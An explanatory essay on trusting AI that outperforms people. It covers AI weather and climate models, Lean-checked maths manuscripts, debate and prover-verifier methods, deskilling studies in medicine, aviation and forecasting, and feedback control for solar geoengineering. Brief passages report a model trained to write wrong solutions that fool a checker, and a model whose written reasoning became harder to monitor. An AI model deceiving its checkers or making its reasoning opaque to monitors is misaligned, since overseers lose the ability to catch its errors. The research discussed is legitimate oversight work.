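On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any of the 50 physics-based forecasts made only 12 hours earlier had predicted. The statistical correction fixed much of this underprediction, but the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often.

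Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to struggle with record-breaking weather as single AI forecasts do, because both learn from the same history. These results suggest otherwise, at least for heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also favours AI. After a statistical correction to every model, two AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including those for wind and rain.

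Even so, datasets differ on which records occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 using ERA5 and 795,818 using ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI systems clearly beat the physics ensemble when judged against the operational analysis, but developers had adapted the systems to that dataset. The results were mixed with ERA5. The AI systems did better again when judged against data from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores 7% to 19% better. They still missed about half of the stations' records completely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

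The study covers one year and one variable, and the physics ensemble has since become more detailed. Its results do not carry over to the strongest cyclones, which are too rare for this kind of count. Sun and colleagues found that a model failed to forecast those cyclones when all strong storms were removed from its training data. For heat, though, people did check answers they could not have produced. This took several teams, and it worked because they could soon compare the forecasts with the actual weather.

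### What happens in a warmer world

A projection for 2080 describes a climate that is missing from the records. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight AI models from six groups could simulate such a climate. The models learned from the weather of 1979 to 2014, then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 from sea surface temperatures. The organisers did not let them use the amount of CO2 in the air, because it rises steadily and a network can use it to tell the date and memorise when each El Niño happened instead of learning how the climate works.

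Most of the models reproduced the average climate more closely than a standard physics-based model did. This result is less impressive because the models had learned from the same data that the researchers used to score them. Some also underestimated the warming since 2015.

The organisers then made the whole sea surface 2°C warmer, and later 4°C warmer. Nobody has observed such a world, so they compared the results with the expectation from physics that land warms more than the sea. Two of the AI models came close to this pattern, two others left out the extra warming over land, and three made the land cooler, which is not plausible.

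One of those three, cBottle, had reproduced the pattern of past warming about as well as the physics-based model, so comparing it with the past had not revealed the fault. The researchers could recognise the fault because scientists know why land warms faster. Land has less water to evaporate, and evaporation carries heat away. A person without that knowledge would have had no good way to choose between the eight conflicting answers.

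Google's NeuralGCM, one of the more successful models, combines physics with machine learning. A conventional program calculates how air moves between large grid cells, and a neural network estimates the effects of things too small for the grid, such as clouds. The developers trained the two parts together, so the network learned to correct this particular program's errors. The model also calculates rainfall from a water budget, so rain has to come from water that was already in the air or evaporated from the ground.

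These rules still apply in a climate the network was not trained on, although its estimates of clouds may not. The rules may explain why NeuralGCM did well, but DLESyM, a model without such physics, also got the land roughly right. DLESyM extends its map of sea temperatures over land, so when the organisers warmed the sea, its inputs over land became warmer too. This may have helped, though Henn and colleagues did not think differences in how the models handled sea temperatures could explain all the results.

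Another solution is to train an AI on simulations of warmer climates. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes ACE2-SOM, a model trained on simulations with today's CO2, twice as much and four times as much. At three times today's CO2, it reproduced heavy rainfall more accurately than a coarser version of the physics-based model that generated its training data. This test was easier because that CO2 level lies between two in the training data. The original problem also remains, because an AI that imitates a physics-based model will reproduce its mistakes.

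### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can settle a question without waiting, and a computer can sometimes check one that no person understands. People write proofs for a computer to check in a language like Lean, whose software accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. They can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs contained no placeholders.

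On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set, 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean proof.

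OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

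As late as 29 November, Infobae counted only three withdrawals. That could mean the manuscripts are mostly sound or that few people have read them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

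Without a formal proof, even the company that built a model can misjudge the model's work. In February OpenAI tried ten research problems that mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

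A complete Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, apart from the small chance of a fault in the checking software. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what its readers think, because a mistaken definition can make an impressive-looking theorem nearly trivial. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a careless definition of average emissions per coal plant would give zero for a country with no coal plants.

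The check also doesn't show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but GPT-5 had only found existing papers that contained the solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

A Lean proof also does not help anyone understand the result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. If that paper has a Lean proof, he can rely on the result, but he may learn nothing from it that would help him solve the next problem.

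Formal proof could help with parts of a climate proposal. An engineer might ask for a proof that a program controlling a grid will never send more power down a line than the line can carry. The proof would apply only to the line as the equations describe it, so somebody would still have to measure the real line. No proof can show how a forest will respond to drought or whether voters will keep a carbon tax.

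### Making answers easier to judge

When people cannot prove an answer correct or test it quickly, they have to judge the machine's reasoning, so researchers have tried to make it easier to follow.

In a 2025 paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether chess grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal calculations that corresponded to ideas about good play. They kept the ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved new puzzles.

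All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles. This suggests that people can learn from a machine's knowledge even when nobody has put it into words. But the study had only four players and no control group, and the players had spent most of their lives on chess. A minister reading a 400-page energy plan has no such training, and no series of puzzles to show her immediately whether she has understood it.

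Researchers can also train a model to write more clearly. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, people with limited time made more mistakes in judging its solutions. They then trained it against a smaller model that checked its work. In one role, the larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that the checker accepted. In another, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that fooled the checker, and the checker learned to catch more of these. People judged the solutions it wrote in the first role more accurately, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone.

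Another method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one AI claims that 10,403 is prime, the other can point out that 101 is a factor, and the judge can check by dividing. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People who heard two AIs argue judged the claims 4% to 10% more accurately than people who talked to a single AI adviser. Debate also helped people who started out sceptical of mainstream science, though less than it helped others.

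These claims had known answers, and the AIs could point to published evidence. There may be little such evidence for a new way to cool the planet. If both AIs share a mistaken belief, neither will challenge it. If an argument is long enough, even an honest AI may be unable to show the judge where the flaw is.

Explanations also don't help if people ignore them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how cancer patients will fare and shows doctors a gallery of similar past patients, so that they can see what each prediction is based on. The doctors who helped build the system liked the gallery, but other users didn't use it or see its value. Some clinicians trusted predictions that the developers knew were wrong, which is a clear example of automation bias, though the paper reports one team's experience and not a controlled study.

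A small German pilot found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty to students and academic staff, nearly all of whom used AI daily. The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, where people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The final round had only 23 people and no group worked without AI, so the study cannot show that AI caused the gap.

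One way to check AI is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or their programs check it for signs of error or deception. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer, but people lose a useful source of warnings if they can no longer follow it.

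### Experiments that would give an answer

Researchers could test an AI climate model by treating one physics-based model as if it were the real world. They would train the AI only on that model's simulation of 1979 to 2014, have it predict the same model's 2080, and compare the prediction with the simulation right away. Success with several quite different physics-based models would be good evidence that an AI can learn from one climate how another will behave. If AIs failed this test, nobody should rely on their projections of the real 2080, however well they matched the past.

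In mathematics, no special experiment should be needed to get the evidence, because OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs to its collection. The share of results that turn out to be wrong will be a fair estimate of how often such a model makes mistakes its makers overlook, provided the company also reports the results it tries and fails to formalise. Independent mathematicians could get an estimate sooner by thoroughly reviewing 50 randomly chosen unchecked manuscripts. If they found no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

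The most useful experiment would test people on the kind of answer they may one day have to judge. Researchers could give several hundred engineers and officials AI-written plans for a power grid or a flood defence, with serious flaws planted in half of them. Some participants would work alone, some would hear two AIs debate the plan, and some would get a version written to be easy to check. The researchers would count how many flaws each group found and how many sound plans it rejected, then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If people with help kept finding nearly all the flaws, it would be reasonable to let machines propose plans that no person could have written. If they found fewer with each generation, governments would have good reason to accept only answers they can test before relying on them.

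## Do people lose skills when machines outperform them?

An engineer must know how a power grid behaves to find the flaws in an AI's plan for it, and she learns much of that by running one. If a machine takes over because it does the job better, the people who are supposed to check its plans may gradually become less able to find those flaws.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators in industrial control rooms could lose their skills. Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are slow and unreliable. But they still leave the operators to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

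Suppose 20 engineers in a control room deal with 1,000 disturbances a year, or 50 each. If a machine handles 98% of them, each engineer gets one a year, and it will probably be a hard one.

### How an unused skill decays

One of the problems Bainbridge described is that such an engineer controls the process less smoothly when she has to take over. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. A veteran who has only watched for years may behave like the beginner. If the readings then swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her adjustment.

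Her knowledge of the plant also gets harder to recall, because people remember best what they use often. A classroom course is a poor substitute, since people build this kind of knowledge by trying things and seeing the results.

An engineer who takes over from a machine also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer responding to an alarm has no time for that, and the machine may have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. These problems would hinder even an engineer who had lost no skill, so a bad takeover is not by itself evidence of skill loss.

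Bainbridge noted that the people monitoring the first automated plants had once run them by hand. They relied on skills that their successors would never have the chance to acquire. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "deskilling" in medical training, which is losing a skill through disuse, and "never-skilling", which is failing to acquire it. It adds "mis-skilling", which is learning something wrong that looks like real competence.

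A refresher course may be enough for a veteran who has lost a skill, but a newcomer who never gained it has to learn it from the start. Researchers can detect skill loss by testing the same people before and after they start using a machine. To find out whether a machine keeps people from gaining a skill, they have to compare beginners who trained with it and beginners who trained without it.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

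The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of how well a doctor finds adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence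 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise objections other researchers have published. One is that the two groups of patients differed, since the later group was slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Poland had also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, so the doctors may have worked faster. Nobody can check, because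 the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths.

The examinations with AI give another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The doctors' skills may have declined by more than the AI could offset, but the AI may also have helped less than it did in the trials, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

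Critics also point out that the study's secondary outcomes did not clearly fall. This objection is weak for the average number of adenomas found per examination, which dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by about as much, though the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drop in adenomas per examination. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first.

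The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. People with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next, with or without AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in a larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

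| Examinations in which doctors found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' last figure is higher than their first partly because three doctors with low rates did few examinations in the final phase. The AI helped these doctors while it was on. Once the researchers allowed for differences between them, they did about as well after losing the AI as before getting it, so they had neither lost nor clearly gained skill. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's results are uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%, so the study does not prove the Polish one wrong.

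Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect of AI may wear off. If it does, the Polish doctors probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma, but may have been looking less carefully because they had got used to AI's help. Both teams cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on.

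The existing evidence can't show which explanation is right. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that nobody has established how large such effects are or how long they last.

### Learning with a machine that gives the answer

Testing whether people fail to gain a skill is easier than testing whether they lose one, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

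Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Over four lessons, some pupils practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, and others had a chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a version that gave hints instead of answers and was set up with the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

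*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran for Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. In the trial, 52 programmers had to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz without the assistant.

Two larger online projects had opposite results. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not Cheating*, had more than 2,000 adults practise writing cover letters, with or without AI, and tested them a day later.

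| Trial | With AI, compared with people who had none | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot that gave hints | Practice scores 127% higher | No clear difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | About two minutes faster, possibly by chance | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% |
| Liu and colleagues | Better performance | Worse performance, and more people gave up |
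| Lira and colleagues | Less effort | Better letters |

The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so some pupils may have learned its mistakes. Today's models would make few errors in school mathematics, but pupils might then be even more inclined to copy.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers using the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or kept asking it to fix errors, averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more. Programmers who asked only about ideas were also among the fastest. But each group had only two to seven members. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may simply have been keener to learn.

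The gap between people who had AI and those who didn't was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This is worrying because people need the same skill to check code that an AI has written.

Cover letters may have given the opposite result because people can learn to write one by reading a good example, whereas reading a worked solution lets students skip the steps that the exam will test. Good teaching design also seems to help. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students learned more from an AI tutor that took them through problems step by step than from a well-taught class on the same material.

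These trials are strong evidence that copying a machine's answers is a bad way to learn, but much weaker evidence about what happens over a career, because they tested people within minutes, days or weeks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the early studies of AI do not establish a lasting decline after people lose access to it.

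### Why surveys tell us less

Surveys can follow people for longer, but they make it hard to separate the effects of AI from other influences. In the German pilot by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of people who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96% in six months. However, people joined and left between the three rounds, which had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so part of the rise may be due to changes in who answered. In the last round, each person accounted for more than four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they recruited participants from their own campus and ran no statistical tests.

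People are also poor judges of what they have learned. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less.

Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output. Their confidence may have made them careless, or they may have given the AI easy tasks that needed little checking. Because the survey measured confidence and critical thinking at the same time, its results don't show which explanation is right.

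### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, so their experience is better evidence of its long-run effects. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two copilots, who were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected, had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had not learned that skill in the first place.

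Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to retain these skills better.

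Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found more loss of manual flying skill. They had 126 pilots fly a precise approach manually in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots.

The two results are compatible, since a pilot can fly safely but less precisely. In a 1998 review of experiments on unused skills, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills generally faded more than physical ones. Grid engineers and climate scientists do mostly mental work, so their skills may be more at risk than a pilot's skill at landing by hand.

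Flying became much safer over the decades in which pilots handed more of it to machines, partly because of that automation. An airline that banned autopilots to preserve its pilots' skills would put more passengers in danger. The loss of skill matters mainly in the rare emergencies that automation can't handle.

### Weather forecasters

In 1977, Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the US National Weather Service, gave weather forecasters their first warning about relying on computers. He saw colleagues passing on computer guidance with little thought of their own, which he called "meteorological cancer". He feared that forecasters would stop practising their science and merely relay the computer's output.

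Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass (2005) later measured how much forecasters improved on that guidance by comparing official forecasts for 29 American locations with an average of several statistically corrected computer forecasts. Over a year, the average was at least as accurate as the forecasters at nearly all the locations. The forecasters did best compared with the average when predicting the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

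David Novak and colleagues (2014) studied forecasters at a national centre that specialises in rain and temperature. Their forecasts of heavy rain a day ahead beat those of the two main American models by 20% to 40%, and those of a leading European model by 5% to 15%. But the forecasters could not beat the best corrected computer forecasts of maximum temperature several days ahead.

Forecasters' advantage over the computer can shrink without any loss of skill, so this doesn't prove that Snellman was right. Suppose a forecaster working alone has an average error of 3°C. If the computer's error falls from 4°C to 2°C, she goes from beating it to losing to it, even though her own skill hasn't changed. To show a loss, researchers would have to test forecasters without guidance, on the same kind of weather, decades apart. Nobody seems to have done this.

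The measurements show that human forecasters help most in unusual weather, when some AI weather models are also weakest. So forecasters may still need to know a great deal about the atmosphere, even if the computer's forecast is right on most days.

### Skills that improved and skills nobody missed

The best evidence that people can get better after a machine overtakes them comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning.

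The quality of human play in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. Some of the gain may come from memory, because players can learn the openings a program plays most often, and a similar program then scores their moves. But they played these games without a machine's help, so they had at least learned something they could use alone.

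Go players have unusual reasons to keep their skills. They have to compete without the machine, and afterwards they can compare each of their moves with the machine's. A grid engineer whose employer wants the cheapest schedule every hour has no similar contest to prepare for.

Older tools did less harm than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But the clearest gains came when pupils could also use calculators in the test, and the review of 79 studies found some harm to basic skills in one year group, aged about nine or ten. Margondai and colleagues also cite a review covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence that technology protects the mind, because people in cognitive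 decline may stop using it.

Many skills have disappeared without much regret. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but bridges are no less safe, because calculators are cheap and easy to check against one another. Other skills turned out to be worth keeping. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in the 2010s because an enemy could jam satellite signals.

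Before a power company lets its engineers lose a skill, it could ask whether anyone needs that skill to notice the machine's errors or to take over if the machine fails. Engineers probably lose little by forgetting how to calculate a power flow by hand, as long as they can still tell when a calculated flow is absurd, which is one of the company's checks on the machine.

### Remedies and their costs

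The obvious remedy is to practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. In a 1996 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring an automated system in a simulated cockpit were better at noticing its failures after they had done the task themselves for ten minutes.

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. The Polish study gives reason to doubt that this is enough to preserve their skills. Its doctors did 47% of examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent practice without it was not enough to prevent that fall.

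When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they miss some adenomas that the AI would have helped them find. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points. If the clinic turned the AI off one day in five, doctors would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients a year. Now suppose this practice prevented the entire 6-point fall in detection seen in Poland, and the AI broke down on ten of the clinic's 250 working days. On those days, doctors would find adenomas in two or three more patients than they would have without the practice. They would do better to practise on recorded examinations, unless practising on patients also helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

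Simulators avoid the harm to patients and passengers, but they cost money and take up staff time. Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach operators the basic behaviour of a plant, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems instead of set responses. She also saw that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. A company that automates its control room to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for that training.

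An easier remedy is to have people answer before they see the machine's answer. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment where about 1,200 people worked on mathematics problems. Explanations from a language model helped people learn, and helped most when people had first tried the problem themselves.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, using decisions about food with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. All three methods made people less likely to follow bad advice than showing them the advice with an explanation. But people liked the most effective methods least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. The study measured only how much people relied on the advice during the task, so it doesn't show whether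 these methods help people keep their skills.

The machine can also withhold its answer altogether. In experiments by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022), people learned about nutrition when an AI gave them only an explanation and left the decision to them, but not when it also recommended a choice. The Turkish chatbot that gave hints worked on the same principle, though teachers had to prepare material for each problem. This design suits a school or training course better than an emergency, when an engineer needs the answer at once.

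General lessons about the weaknesses of AI seem less promising. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

### Testing grid engineers and climate scientists

No study discussed here measured how working with AI affects the unaided skills of grid engineers or climate scientists. A study of grid engineers would be fairly easy to set up, because grid operators already train staff on simulators.

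Several grid companies could randomly assign some of their engineers to work with an AI that recommends schedules and responses to faults, and the rest to work as before. Every six months for two years, all the engineers would handle simulated faults without AI. Assessors who did not know which group an engineer was in would score the results. The companies would then withdraw the AI and test everyone again three months later. Both groups should include trainees and veterans.

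If engineers normally handle 70% of faults correctly and a fall to 60% would be serious, the study would need about 70 engineers in each group, each handling ten faults, to detect that fall. This assumes that each engineer's results are only moderately correlated across faults. Separate results for trainees and veterans would require a larger study. One control room would not have enough engineers, but a few large operators could run the study together.

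If veterans did worse while they had the AI and recovered after losing it, they probably paid less attention while using it, and companies should change how people work with it. If they did not recover, they would have lost a skill and would need regular practice. If only the trainees fell behind, companies should make them learn the job by hand before giving them the AI.

Climate scientists have no standard simulator, but researchers could test them by planting faults in the output of climate models, such as land that cools when the sea warms, and asking them to find the faults without help. About 140 doctoral students could take part. For the first two years, half would be free to use AI for their analysis, and half would have to write down what they expected, and why, before asking it. They would take the test at the end of the second year. A comparison with students who used no AI would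 be cleaner, but few students would now agree to that, and supervisors could hardly enforce it.

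## What happens when a machine that society depends on fails or is withdrawn?

A power company whose engineers are losing a skill can retrain them, as long as it still employs them and has another way to run the grid in the meantime. If it has neither the engineers nor another way to run the grid, it depends on the machine, and a fault that would once have been minor can become an emergency.

The novelist E. M. Forster imagined an extreme case in *The Machine Stops* (1909). In the story, people live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine brings them air, food and music at the press of a button. When it begins to fail, they complain to a committee and get used to foul bathwater and mouldy fruit. Then the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks too. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, so nobody can mend it, and the people die.

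### How a useful tool becomes hard to give up

Suppose an AI takes over scheduling at a grid company, which spends €2 million a year on backup engineers and software that could do the job if the AI failed. The chance of a long failure is 2% a year, and one would cost the company €50 million without the backup. That is an expected loss of €1 million a year, so the company saves money on average by dropping the backup.

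Ten years later, the AI controls factories and a million home batteries, and a long failure would cost €500 million. The expected loss is now €10 million a year, five times what the backup used to cost. But the engineers have retired, and training replacements would take years. The company might also pay only a tenth of the damage and leave the rest to its customers. Its expected loss would then still be €1 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to rebuild the backup.

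Public bodies can get into the same position. *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that the Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million working hours by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. In 2026, AI users experienced a suspension that lasted 18 days. If the Danish staff had left by 2035, a suspension of that length would leave about 2.5 million hours of work with nobody to do it.

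In November 2026, Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world for a few days, which showed how much Britain's public services relied on one supplier. Nearly all National Health Service trusts had trouble with email, and some medical staff went back to paper records, according to Breese (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*. Hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans, and courts delayed or cancelled cases. Police forces could not receive online crime reports, so they asked people to phone. Services suffered even where people could still use paper and telephones. Microsoft's AI assistant also stopped working, but this was not mainly an AI failure.

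A foreign government or company could also cut off such a system deliberately. Two months before the outage, *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'* (Koopman, 2026) reported a warning that the British government had "no plan" for this.

### Solar geoengineering and the warming it would hide

With solar geoengineering, people would depend on a physical process as well as on staff and software. In the most studied proposal, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, to reflect a little sunlight. The particles would mask the warming from CO2 without removing the CO2, and they would gradually fall out of the air, so people would have to keep replacing them.

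Nobody can calculate in advance exactly how much to spray. In simulations, researchers use a feedback rule that compares the temperature with a target each year and adjusts the next year's injection. In a simple form:

next year's injection = planned amount + *a* × this year's error + *b* × the sum of all errors so far

Suppose the plan is to inject 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the planet is 0.1°C too warm, and the errors so far add up to 0.3°C. If *a* is 10 million tonnes per degree and *b* is 5 million, the injection is 10 + 1 + 1.5 = 12.5 million tonnes. The last term keeps growing until a persistent error is gone, so the rule can reach the target even if researchers were somewhat wrong about how strongly the particles cool the planet.

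Ben Kravitz and colleagues (2017) used a rule of this kind in a climate model, with injections at four latitudes. They set targets for the average temperature, the difference between the two hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) explains that several sites are useful because different combinations can produce a layer that is even, thicker towards one pole, or thicker towards both. The rule kept all three measures near their 2020 levels until 2099, despite very high simulated emissions. By then it required 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. It had no target for rainfall, which fell below its 2020 level.

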